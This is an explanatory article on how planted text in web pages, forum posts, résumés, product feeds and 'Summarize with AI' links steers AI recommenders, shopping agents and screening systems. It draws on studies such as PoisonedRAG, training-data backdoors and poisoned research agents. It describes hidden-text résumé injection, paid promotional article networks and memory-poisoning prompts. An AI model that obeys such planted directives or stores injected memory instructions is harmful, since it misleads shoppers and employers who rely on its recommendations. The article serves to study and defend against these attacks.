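# Manipulation of AI recommendations through planted documents, résumés and product text

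## How a recommendation is made from other people's text

Manipulation of AI recommendations is the practice of placing text, called planted text, where an AI system will read it, in order to change what the system recommends. These systems suggest products and restaurants, sort job applicants, or buy things on a person's behalf. They run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate text in response to their input. A model's training provides little information about current products and nothing about a particular applicant, so the system gives the model web pages, résumés and product listings to read. Sellers and applicants write much of this text, and they stand to gain from the recommendation.

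*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

### A web-connected assistant

When someone asks a chatbot for a quiet electric kettle, the chatbot first turns the request into searches. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to outside search providers, and may send narrower queries after seeing the first results. It can also use what it has stored about the user, so that a vegan in San Francisco who asks for restaurants gets a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. Google describes a similar step, called query fan-out, in its advice to website owners. For example, a question about a weedy lawn sets off further simultaneous searches for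 herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

The search engine returns pages in order of rank. The system gives the model the top few pages along with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer, usually a ranked list with links. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The documents fetched for one query are called the retrieved set.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, whose benchmark FORGE tests assistants on doctored web pages, write the process compactly:

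E = S(q; W) = {w₁, …, w_K}

y ~ p_θ( · | E, q)

Here W is the open web, q the query and S the search engine. E, the retrieved set, contains the K pages that S returns for q; Luo and Chen set K to ten. In the second line, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, given E and q, and the system draws the answer y according to those probabilities. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. Because the answer is drawn at random, two people who ask the same question on the same day can get slightly different lists.

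When someone publishes new pages, F, the web becomes W′ = W ∪ F, the retrieved set becomes E′ = S(q; W′), and the answer comes from p_θ( · | E′, q). The user may then get a different recommendation, although θ and q have not changed and whoever published F had no access to the model and never saw the user's prompt.

Planted pages can affect the recommendation only by changing E. If none of them reaches the top K and they don't change the order of the other pages, then E′ equals E and the planting has no effect. A planter's first problem is therefore to get a page retrieved. Because K is fixed, a new page that gets in also pushes out an old one, removing somebody else's text. Query fan-out complicates this slightly, because E then combines the results of several searches and a page can get in through any of them. Planting is easier for somebody who can edit a page that already ranks well,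 because they don't need to get a new one retrieved.

An invented example shows how small a change to the sources can alter a recommendation. An assistant fetches five pages to answer a question about kettles: two magazine tests, two retailers' listings and, ranked first, a forum thread. The thread is user-generated content, meaning any account holder can post there. Overnight, a new account adds a reply saying that a kettle called the Venlow, which no other page mentions, is nearly silent after a year of daily use. The next morning, another user asks the assistant the same question.

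| Place | Before the reply | After the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ossel | Venlow |
| 2 | Pellam | Ossel |
| 3 | Hartsby | Pellam |
| 4 | Quorley | Hartsby |
| 5 | Tarnwick | Quorley |

The question, the model and four of the five pages are the same on both days. But because of one forum reply, the Venlow goes to the top, four kettles drop a place each, and the Tarnwick, whose makers will probably never read the reply, is no longer recommended.

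### A résumé screen

An employer's screening system reads résumés directly from applicants, so text planted in a résumé reaches the model without first having to outrank other documents in a search.

A résumé usually arrives as a PDF. Software extracts the text, and a parser may then sort it into fields such as past employers, job titles, degrees and skills. The model receives the result with the job description and returns a judgement. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, write this judgement as a function f_θ(J, R) of the job description J and the résumé R, with three possible results: no match (0), potential match (1) and strong match (2). They count an attack as successful when the model puts the altered résumé in a higher class than the original. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*,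 instead give the model ten résumés at once and require it to rank them from 1 to 10 without ties.

The choice between these designs affects whom a manipulation harms. When a model labels each résumé separately, one applicant's undeserved "strong match" doesn't harm the others until the employer runs short of interview slots. In a strict ranking, each place that one applicant gains moves another applicant down.

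Résumés are peculiar at the extraction step because software can extract text that a recruiter doesn't see. The recruiter sees the page as it is displayed on a screen, while the extractor reads the characters stored in the file, whether or not they are visible. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of this hidden text: letters in the colour of the background, type too small to notice, text beyond the edge of the page, and text on layers that the display leaves out.

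Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who knows that employers commonly use automated screening and fully controls the PDF, but cannot see the employer's prompts or test a draft on the system. That seems realistic. A kettle seller, by contrast, can test his product text by asking a public assistant about kettles as often as he likes.

### A shopping agent

A shopping agent goes one step further than an assistant and acts. It reads a catalogue, compares the entries and picks one to buy.

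Much of the catalogue comes from the sellers. OpenAI's *Key concepts*, a guide for merchants, describes how shops send in a regularly refreshed file of identifiers, descriptions, prices, stock and delivery options, which ChatGPT draws on when it presents products. Google likewise advises shops that product feeds can help their goods appear in AI answers. Other agents visit a shop's website. Google says these browser agents may examine an image of the page, the code structure underneath it, and the accessibility tree, a simplified version of the page that screen readers use. An agent that reads the underlying structure may pick up text that a human would miss, while one that works only from the image tends to miss it too.

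In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop to study how an AI agent chooses a product. The agent opens the shop, takes a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, and receives a general instruction to choose something that would suit a typical person. It gives its reasons and then calls a function that puts one product in the basket. In another version, the agent gets only a ranked list of product data, without pictures. The researchers also let a seller's AI rewrite a product's description, and in some trials the rewrite alone changed what the agent bought.

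When an AI agent buys a kettle for someone, that person sees only the kettle it chose, not a list of options to compare. For now, people often still make the purchase themselves. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reports that in March 2026 OpenAI shifted the emphasis of ChatGPT shopping from checkout inside the chat to browsing and side-by-side comparison. Planted text in a listing can affect both kinds of shopping, since the comparison draws on the same descriptions.

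### Claims and directives, hidden and visible text

Planted text comes in two kinds according to its content. A claim states something favourable as if it were fact. A directive tells the model what to do. Whether a human reader can see the text is a separate matter, and any combination can occur. The invented Venlow kettle will serve for all four:

| | Visible text | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | A forum reply, in ordinary type, calls the Venlow the quietest kettle its writer has owned. | The seller's page carries the same sentence in white letters on a white background. |
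| **Directive** | A line in the product description asks AI assistants to list the Venlow first. | The seller's page carries the same request in type too small to read. |

Which checks can catch planted text depends on whether it is hidden or visible and whether it is a directive or a claim. Comparing the extracted text with the displayed page can expose hidden directives and hidden claims, but it doesn't help with a visible forum reply. A directive can be recognized by its form, since an honest product description has little reason to address an AI assistant. Catching a false claim about a kettle requires knowing or finding out the facts. A true claim can also be planted text if its author put it there to change the ranking, and the border with ordinary advertising is not sharp.

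Researchers use other names for directives and claims. Zhang and colleagues call directives "instruction injection" and claims "data injection". In their collection of real résumés, the claims, mostly concealed skills and experience, far outnumber the directives. Baxi and colleagues use the terms "instructive" and "descriptive" injection, and their descriptive version is a sentence of praise that adds no qualification. In Mu and colleagues' scheme, instruction attacks are directives, while fabricated experience and invisible keywords are claims. A hidden list of skills is a claim even without a full sentence, because it implies to the model that the applicant has those skills. Luo and Chen use "web-content pollution" to mean visible claims on web pages.

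Indirect prompt injection means putting instructions to a model inside material that the model was only meant to read, so every directive in a web page, résumé or listing is a case of it. Some researchers also apply the term to claims, so their figures for "prompt injection" can include a résumé that contains only a hidden skills list. The idea dates from 2023, when *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could steer applications such as Microsoft's Bing Chat by leaving prompts in data the application was likely to retrieve. The paper also showed that instructions on a web page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

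Directives can work because the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved pages all reach the model as text, one after another. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of the security weaknesses of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs commands typed into a form. Better separation would help against directives but would do much less about claims, because an assistant has to use some of the favourable statements in the retrieved pages to recommend a kettle from them.

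### An answer that looks normal

The second kettle list has five entries, all of them kettles, and the model neither refused the request nor broke a rule. Luo and Chen stress that an assistant that reads polluted web pages still performs its task and stays within its policies, so the usual warning signs (strange instructions, out-of-place passages, trigger words, a refusal that gives way) are weak or absent.

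The links do not help much either, because the answer reports its source accurately and the problem is in the source itself. A careful user who clicks on the source for the Venlow finds a real forum thread with a real reply that supports the recommendation.

Directives are easier to spot, but only for someone who reads the input, and the user sees only the output. An assistant that follows a request to list the Venlow first may produce the same list as one that relied on the forum reply. NIST similarly observes that indirect prompt injection often changes a model's behaviour in subtle ways that the end user may not notice.

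The user does not see the list that would have appeared without the planted text. A user who remembers last week's answer cannot conclude much from a change, because new products come out, shops update their pages, and the model's answers vary from one run to the next. Only the operator can make the comparison properly, by keeping the retrieved pages and running the model again without the suspect passage. Similarly, a recruiter with many résumés rated "strong match" has no obvious reason to single out the one that should have been rated "potential match".

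### Poisoned training data and jailbreaks

This attack resembles two better-known attacks on language models, and the formula helps distinguish them. Planted text changes W, and through it E, whereas training-data poisoning changes the model itself, θ.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed poisoned documents into the training text. With 250 poisoned documents, though not with 100, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text.

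Both attacks can succeed with few documents, but they call for different remedies. A poisoned model keeps its fault after the documents have vanished from the web, and anyone who uses the trigger can set it off. In the same study, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. A planted page affects only the queries that retrieve it, and only for as long as they do. If the forum's moderators delete the Venlow reply and the search engine updates its index, the retrieved set goes back to what it was and the model needs no repair. However, developers also gather training text from the public web, so a page planted to influence searches could end up in a later model's training data.

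Jailbreaking goes through the user's prompt. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack in which the system's main user tries to get round restrictions on the model's output, for instance to obtain instructions it would normally refuse to give. Mu and colleagues distinguish it from résumé manipulation by purpose, since a jailbreaker wants forbidden content and an applicant wants a favourable decision. A jailbreaker also gets what he asked for, whereas NIST notes that indirect prompt injection often harms the main user. For example, a shopper ends up with a worse kettle, or an employer interviews the wrong person and overlooks a better applicant. Safeguards that screen conversations for harmful content are unlikely to catch this manipulation, because a product recommendation is not harmful content.

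## Who is already planting text for AI systems to read

Ordinary businesses, rather than hackers, do most of the documented planting. Many buy it as a service called generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing or placing content so that AI answers mention or favour it.

| Who writes | Where | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| GEO agencies | Articles on open publishing platforms, under accounts the agency controls | Fees from clients who want to appear in AI answers |
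| Sellers posing as ordinary users | Forum threads and replies | Sales without an advertising bill |
| Companies with their own websites | Rankings of products in their own field; buttons that open an assistant | Mentions in later answers |
| Listed companies and their PR firms | Material that investors' chatbots may read | A better impression before results come out |
| Operators of fake shops | Sites that imitate a known retailer | Payments and card details |
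| Job applicants | Their own résumés, sometimes in hidden text | An interview |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. The row about investors rests on the word of a GEO executive, who told Caixin Global (2026) that listed companies now meet with PR firms and vendors before they report results, to influence what investors hear from AI. For the Chinese trade in paid articles, researchers have hundreds of thousands of pages they can count.

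### The paid-article trade in China

On 15 March 2026 the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) covered GEO in its yearly consumer-rights programme. China Media Project (2026) describes how an industry insider, at CCTV's request, spent one afternoon making up a fitness wristband called the Apollo-9 with "quantum entanglement sensing". The insider used Liqing, a program sold openly on a Chinese shopping site, to publish reviews by customers and experts who did not exist. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband, and three days later several chatbots were. Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, relays the South China Morning Post's report that two chatbots in the broadcast ranked the Apollo-9 among their top choices when asked in general terms for smart health bracelets.

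The request did not mention the Apollo-9, so the wristband had to compete with real products for its place. This makes the demonstration stronger evidence than one in which somebody asks about an invented name that no other page mentions. But it was a demonstration with no paying client, and CCTV did not name the chatbots, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. ByteDance said such systems had not affected its chatbot Doubao, and Alibaba said much the same about the reasoning abilities of its Qwen model.

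CCTV also found organisations doing this in practice. The World Internet Conference (2026) lists mass-published sponsored articles, fabricated product reviews and invented expert credentials among the findings. One vendor told the broadcaster that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could guarantee a top-three place on any AI platform, though this is only a sales claim. A company founder said that every business loves the service and hopes other businesses won't use it.

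Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of the scale in *GEOHunter*. They ordered two promotional articles for a fictitious company and noted which accounts published them. They then picked out the names of more clients from those accounts' other articles and searched three Chinese publishing platforms for the names to find more accounts. They counted an account as part of the network if it had posted in 2025 or later and showed at least one sign of coordination: it covered several clients, shared headlines with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

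They identified 1,985 accounts and 466,357 articles that look like paid promotion. Only the two articles they ordered are certainly paid. For the rest, they relied on headlines, a text classifier and each account's history. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89% of a sample of 153.

These accounts have few followers (the median on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, is nine), so their articles depend on search engines and assistants to reach readers. Most of the articles promote everyday goods and services such as skincare, health products and loans. A typical one puts a shopper's question in the headline and answers it with a ranked list that puts the client first. Such lists grew from 16% of the network's main Bilibili output in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search.

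Tang and colleagues then put shoppers' questions to nine Chinese and American assistants and traced the pages they cited. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages. The share rises to 20% if it includes every page that mentions the relevant client, but some of those pages are genuine press coverage. A second set of questions concerned 14 heavily promoted clients. The client appeared in 52% of the answers, and the leading brand in its category appeared in 68%.

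It is much harder to tell whether the articles caused the clients to appear, and Tang and colleagues claim only an association. Clients that published more did not appear more often, and in a few categories, such as cat food and air conditioners, the client hardly ever appeared.

They look most closely at a bicycle brand. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming it. Most were rankings, some of which described "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. Baidu's assistant repeated this hierarchy in two of three runs. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

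The CCTV programme seems to have changed the trade's style more than its size. The number of Bilibili accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall, but the share of promotions with headlines promising a ranking dropped from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. According to Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), vendors that once offered to influence a model's answers now describe their services as "source management" and improving the "accuracy" of how models understand a brand.

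### Invented topics and a $14 order

Researchers who plant text themselves know what they put on the web and when, so its effect is easier to trace. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, used ordinary accounts to post articles on nine publishing sites. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product, and a matter of opinion that people were already discussing. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers that the researchers could recognize in an answer. They then questioned ten AI search services daily for a week.

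Eight of the ten services cited the made-up concept, but only three cited the product and three the opinion piece. Services also often cited an article without repeating what it said. Once a service had started to cite the product articles, 36.4% of its answers on average linked to one, but only 4.7% repeated any of the planted details. For the made-up concept, the figures were 62.9% and 32.2%.

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that the concept succeeded while other topics mostly failed, which fairly describes the first trial by Liu and colleagues. Their second trial used ten more invented topics, including products, places and foods, with three posts for each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one service, and 32.4% of the 2,100 answers cited a planted post.

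The second trial included no topic with much existing discussion, so it does not overturn the poor result for the opinion piece. A few new posts may have less effect where a lot is already written. Liu and colleagues think so too, but their topics differed in several ways and they do not isolate the cause. Much has already been written about kettles, so the opinion piece's result may be the better guide for a kettle seller. Controlled tests with fake brands address that situation more directly.

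Liu and colleagues also paid a commercial vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor published 13 posts on five sites. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of them and repeated details that no service had produced before the purchase. This casts some doubt on ByteDance's assurance about Doubao, although it was a single order for a topic with no competition. The researchers also found 13 firms advertising GEO or a similar service, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-language market. The English-language firms advertised monitoring and content writing, but not mass posting on other people's sites.

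### Peptide sellers on Reddit

Il Post's *Influenzare le risposte dei chatbot può essere semplice* (2026) quotes RedRover, a firm that sells mass posting in English and promises to publish content through thousands of social media accounts. The article also explains that Reddit is attractive because ChatGPT cites it more than any site except Wikipedia, according to the marketing firm Semrush.

In spring 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community interested in supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, popular in bodybuilding and sometimes sold on a grey market. According to *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026), the moderators said companies selling these treatments had been secretly posting in the community so that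 chatbots would pick up the posts.

This is the moderators' judgement of who was posting and why. They also blamed a surge in AI use and in interest in peptides, so some of the unwanted posts probably came from people with nothing to sell. Their complaint does not show that any chatbot changed its advice. The harm to the forum is clearer, because honest users can no longer start discussions of either subject there.

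### "Summarize with AI" buttons

A forum post can influence anyone who asks an AI system a relevant question, but only while search engines still find it. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a method that reaches one person at a time but can last much longer.

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that links to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot. The link's address contains a prompt, which the assistant acts on when a visitor clicks the button. The prompt may only request a summary of the page, but the ones Microsoft collected also included instructions to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

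The added instruction reaches the assistant as part of the user's own message, not inside a page that the assistant was only meant to read. If the assistant complies, it saves the instruction in its memory, which keeps facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. It then treats the instruction like any preference the user really did ask for, such as a formal tone.

Suppose a shopper clicks such a button on the Venlow maker's blog in March and the assistant stores the instruction. When the shopper asks for a quiet kettle in June, the assistant may favour the Venlow, even if the maker has removed the button and the shopper has forgotten the blog. The pages retrieved in June may contain no planted text, so an operator who checks only those pages could find nothing wrong.

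Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. Some secondary reports wrongly give the number of companies as 50; Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* has the correct figures. All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts put whole passages of advertising copy into the assistant's memory. Companies need little skill to add the buttons, because free code packages and website plugins generate them.

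These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not measure how often an assistant stored the instruction or how much its later recommendations changed. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in Copilot.

Most assistants show their saved memories in the settings, so users can check for planted entries. In Microsoft 365 Copilot the path is Settings, Chat, Copilot chat, Manage settings, Personalization, Saved memories. An entry is worth deleting if it calls a company trusted or authoritative and the user doesn't remember making it. Someone who has clicked many such buttons may prefer to clear the whole memory. Hovering over a button before clicking shows its address, including any prompt inside it. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to justify a suspicious recommendation, but this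 is a weaker check because the justification comes from the same assistant.

Administrators can search for the links with queries that Microsoft has published for its own security software. These search emails and Teams messages for links to assistants whose prewritten prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "citation". Another query lists the users who clicked. Administrators can run a similar search on web proxy logs or browser history. A match means only that someone received or opened such a link, so somebody then has to check that user's saved memories. An empty result doesn't prove that no memory was planted, because the queries go back 30 days at most and a memory can be older.

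### Fake shops in shopping answers

Chatbots sometimes recommend fraudulent shops, which gain more from a recommendation than honest ones do. In November 2026 the company Podqi published a test in which it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands: where to buy them, whether they shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites, meaning ones that impersonated a retailer, revived a dead one or sold knockoffs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and 9% warned against it.

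A company ran the test, and the percentages depend on which sites it classed as risky. The results also do not prove that anyone deliberately steered the chatbots, because a fake shop already has to resemble the real one to fool human visitors, and an assistant may find it in an ordinary search. Small brands fared worst, which could happen with or without deliberate steering, since a fake shop has less competition when little else is written about the brand.

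### Where optimisation ends and manipulation begins

GEO is not dishonest in itself. The name comes from a 2024 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*. According to *SlopShape* (2026), they found that editing a page's content can raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%, while filling it with keywords, an old trick for search engines, achieves little or nothing. The 40% figure measures the page's visibility, not whether the user gets a better answer. GEO advice works for both good and bad pages. Liu and colleagues drew on it when they added statistics, attributed quotations and outside links to planted articles about things that did not exist.

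The industry defends GEO by pointing out that assistants will describe a company whether or not it does anything about it, and may rely on outdated or mistaken pages. *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古廿, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that GEO is worthwhile when it keeps a company's public information accurate, complete and consistent. Users benefit from that too. If a kettle maker publishes a measured noise level and links to the test, an assistant can use better evidence than a forum reply. Wang Dingtao, an official of a Beijing industry alliance, told Beijing Youth Daily that small brands cannot afford to advertise on the big platforms and that AI systems are unlikely to pick them up without help.

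This is a good defence of clear, well-sourced pages, but vendors often sell something else. Wang describes how they usually prove delivery. They ask an assistant a question before the campaign to show that the brand is missing from the answer, then ask again afterwards to show that it appears. A vendor can pass that test with false text as easily as with true text. The test is also not good evidence that the campaign worked, because the answer can change from one run to the next or, as 古廿 points out, with the model, wording or account.

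The simplest test for manipulation is whether the text is true, and this test is enough to identify the worst cases. The Apollo-9 reviews described a product that did not exist, and no label could have made them acceptable. But true statements can manipulate too. A company should not use the offer of a summary to slip an instruction into a visitor's AI memory, even if the company deserves its good reputation.

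The problem there is the concealment. Hidden text in a résumé is wrong for the same reason, even when the applicant has every skill it lists. Authors can also leave the text visible but hide who they are. Liao Chenxi, a marketing professor at CUHK Business School, gives the example of a brand that asks a question on a forum and then answers it from a second account, recommending its own products. Readers are deceived because they think someone with nothing to sell wrote the answer.

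A stricter test is whether the author discloses the commercial interest. Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable as such. Tang and colleagues adopt that standard, which treats an unlabelled article for a paying client as covert advertising even if it is accurate.

Companies that rank their own products are a harder case. According to Il Post, citing The Atlantic, the e-commerce platform Shopify has published at least 60 lists of the best e-commerce platforms and put itself first in every one, and the design company Figma has published at least six lists that it also tops. These lists are planted text, since the companies write them to give chatbots a ready answer. But they are visible and on the company's own website, so visitors can see whose opinion they are reading. That makes them closer to ordinary advertising than to manipulation. The problem arises when an assistant repeats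 the ranking without saying who wrote it, and the assistant seems more to blame for that than Shopify.

An operator will often lack the facts needed to apply the disclosure test. Liu and colleagues note that an AI answer usually shows a link but not who paid for the page, who owns the account or why they posted. They advise against labelling any single page as paid GEO without outside evidence, and suggest instead checking the account's history and whether near-identical posts appeared on several sites at about the same time.

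## How a planted document gets retrieved

The reply praising the Venlow changed the kettle list overnight because the search already ranked that forum thread first. Most people who plant text have no top-ranked page to post on, so their text first has to outscore other documents in a search. That search runs before the model that writes the answer reads any documents.

### How a search scores documents

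Keyword retrieval scores a document by the query's words that appear in it. The standard formula is BM25:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) )

The sum runs over the words t in the query. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in document d, and IDF(t) is larger for words that few documents contain. |d| is the document's length, L is the average length, and k₁ and b are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. With these settings, a word that occurs once in a document of average length adds 1 × IDF to the score. Ten occurrences add 1.96 × IDF, and the total always stays below 2.2 × IDF, so repeating "quiet kettle" soon adds little.

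Embedding retrieval compares meanings instead. An encoder model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system then measures how close each document's vector is to the query's, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. A page that describes a kettle as barely making a sound can match a search for a quiet kettle. Neither method checks whether the page is true or who wrote it.

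In this invented example of one page displacing another, each vector has two numbers, the first for kettles and the second for noise (the numbers in real vectors have no such labels). The query's vector is (0.60, 0.80), and the system keeps the top three pages. The Venlow's maker then publishes a blog post about kettle noise.

| Page | Vector | Similarity to the query | Place before | Place after |
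|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venlow blog post | (0.70, 0.71) | 0.99 | – | 1 |
| Magazine noise test | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 | 1 | 2 |
| Forum thread | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | 2 | 3 |
| Retailer's listing | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 | 3 | 4 (cut) |
| General buying guide | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 | 4 (cut) | 5 (cut) |

The retailer's page is as good a match as before, but the model no longer receives it, or any information about kettles that only this page mentioned.

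Many systems add a second step, re-ranking. The search fetches more pages than the model needs, and a slower program compares them more closely with the query, reorders them and passes on the best few. If the system in the example fetched four pages and a re-ranker chose three, the retailer's page could still take the blog post's place.

### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a planted text can change an answer only if the system retrieves it for the target question and the model gives the planter's answer after reading it. These requirements can conflict. For example, a text that merely repeats the question matches it perfectly but gives the model no answer to copy.

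To test this, they used three collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, two from Wikipedia and one from web documents. For each collection, they picked 100 factual questions, chose a wrong answer to each question, and added five texts per question meant to satisfy both conditions. The simulated attacker could not read the collection or query the retriever or the model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions for the three collections.

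Their comparison attacks show that being retrieved and steering the model both matter. Texts that only repeated the question filled the retrieved set but succeeded just 2% to 6% of the time. Strings optimised to steer the model, without regard to retrieval, were never retrieved and succeeded 1% or 2% of the time.

The headline figures come from tests that favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five texts per question, and the attacker had planted five, which on average filled between 89% and 100% of the places. The model therefore had little or no honest text to compare with them. The questions also had a single right answer, the models are now old, and the attacker could add text directly to the collection. Later tests with products and web pages mostly found lower success rates, and show where the attempts fail.

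### Edited descriptions in a film catalogue

Some recommenders build a vector from what a user has liked, retrieve the catalogue items whose vectors are closest, and have a language model make the final selection. A supplier who writes an item's description can therefore try to move the item's vector.

Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, planted tags on films in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, to promote obscure films and demote popular ones. Tags chosen to suit each film reduced the bias towards popular films by 1% to 6% at the retrieval step. Tags drawn from one pool for the whole catalogue increased it by 49% to 99%, the opposite of the intended effect.

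A second paper, *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2025), tested edits to film descriptions instead of tags. A language model changed about 10% of the words, for example by adding emotional language. With OpenAI's embeddings, the edits raised the films being promoted from an average place of 31.5 to 25.2 at best. With another encoder, Sentence Transformer, the same kinds of edit lowered them from 21.0 to between 29 and 33. Edits meant to demote popular films moved them up at retrieval in all six tests.

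Nazary and colleagues conclude that small edits can significantly promote or demote an item, but at the retrieval step their figures support this only for promotion with one of the two encoders. A likely reason is that an encoder responds mainly to a text's topic, and a gloomy description of a space film is still about space. A supplier who does not know which encoder a shop uses could easily make his own product harder to find with such edits.

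### Private collections and the open web

The film catalogue and the PoisonedRAG collections are closed, so an attacker needs write access to plant a document. An employee, a seller with a product feed, or an applicant who uploads a résumé may have that access. Once added, the planted text has to outrank only the other documents in the collection.

Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but it competes for search rank with every other page on the subject. Rank also depends on factors outside the text, such as links from other sites, and a new page has few links.

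Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a test, OpenRAG-Soc, that falls between the two. It contains 6,200 pages in the style of social media, half of them with hidden or off-screen text, and lets a tester switch between keyword and embedding retrieval. Without defences, models followed a planted directive in 24.9% of queries, although they were instructed to ignore instructions in retrieved text. With both kinds of retrieval, the search ranking got worse as more material was planted. But Guo and Wei search their own index, so their pages are never ranked against those in a live search engine.

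Someone planting a document can avoid that competition by writing on a site that already ranks well. Luo and Chen measured how often this is possible by sorting the 2,250 pages retrieved for their 225 shopping questions by who can publish on them. User-generated content made up 52.4% of first-place results, about a quarter of second- and third-place results, and 23.2% of all results. For 74% of the questions, at least one such page was in the top three.

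These are minimum figures, because Luo and Chen counted unclassified sites as commercial. If all of those sites were user-generated, the user-generated share of first places would be 66.7%. The searches were in Chinese, date from April 2026 and left out video sites, so the proportions may differ for other searches. The user-generated category is also broad. A forum reply joins a thread that may already rank first, while a new article on a blogging platform benefits from the site's reputation but still has to rank as a separate page.

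### Thirteen words on a popular page

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech, studied the forum case in English in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They tested three open-source research agents, programs that run many searches and write a report from the results. Their 176 questions covered 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants. User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved, close to the overall Chinese figure.

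An attacker cannot predict an agent's searches, but different searches on a topic often return the same page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov measure this as recurrence, the share of related questions for which the agent retrieves a given page. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 different questions comparing products.

For each agent and topic, they took the user-generated page that came up most often and added about 13 words promoting an invented name to its search snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows. They then split the result into two steps:

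Pr(name in report) = Pr(page returned) × Pr(name in report | page returned)

Across the three agents, the search returned the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, and the name appeared in 38% to 51% of the reports from those runs. Overall, 22% to 37% of reports contained the name. For the agent Co-STORM, the share was 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or about 31%. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 38% to 51% as the share of all reports that cited the text, but that range covers only runs in which the search returned the page.

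The result depends heavily on the topic. Questions about cancelling a cable subscription kept returning the same forum threads, while questions about weight-loss supplements returned almost no recurring user-generated pages. After moderators of supplement forums complained of planted posts, the researchers ran another 460 questions adapted from such forums. The agent retrieved the planted text in 21.5% of these runs and named the invented compound in 10% of them.

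The researchers added the words to the search results before the agent received them, instead of posting a comment on Reddit. They therefore did not test whether moderators would delete such a comment or whether a search engine would pick it for the snippet. They also chose topics that people were likely to look up on forums. Commercial agents may differ a good deal: user-generated pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent.

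### Text that never reaches the model

Many tests of planted text skip retrieval. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026), for example, edits a page that the system has already fetched, and states that survival in a live search is outside its scope. Luo and Chen also edit pages after retrieval. These tests measure success only after the model has received the text, so their success rates overstate the chance of success for someone who still has to get the text retrieved.

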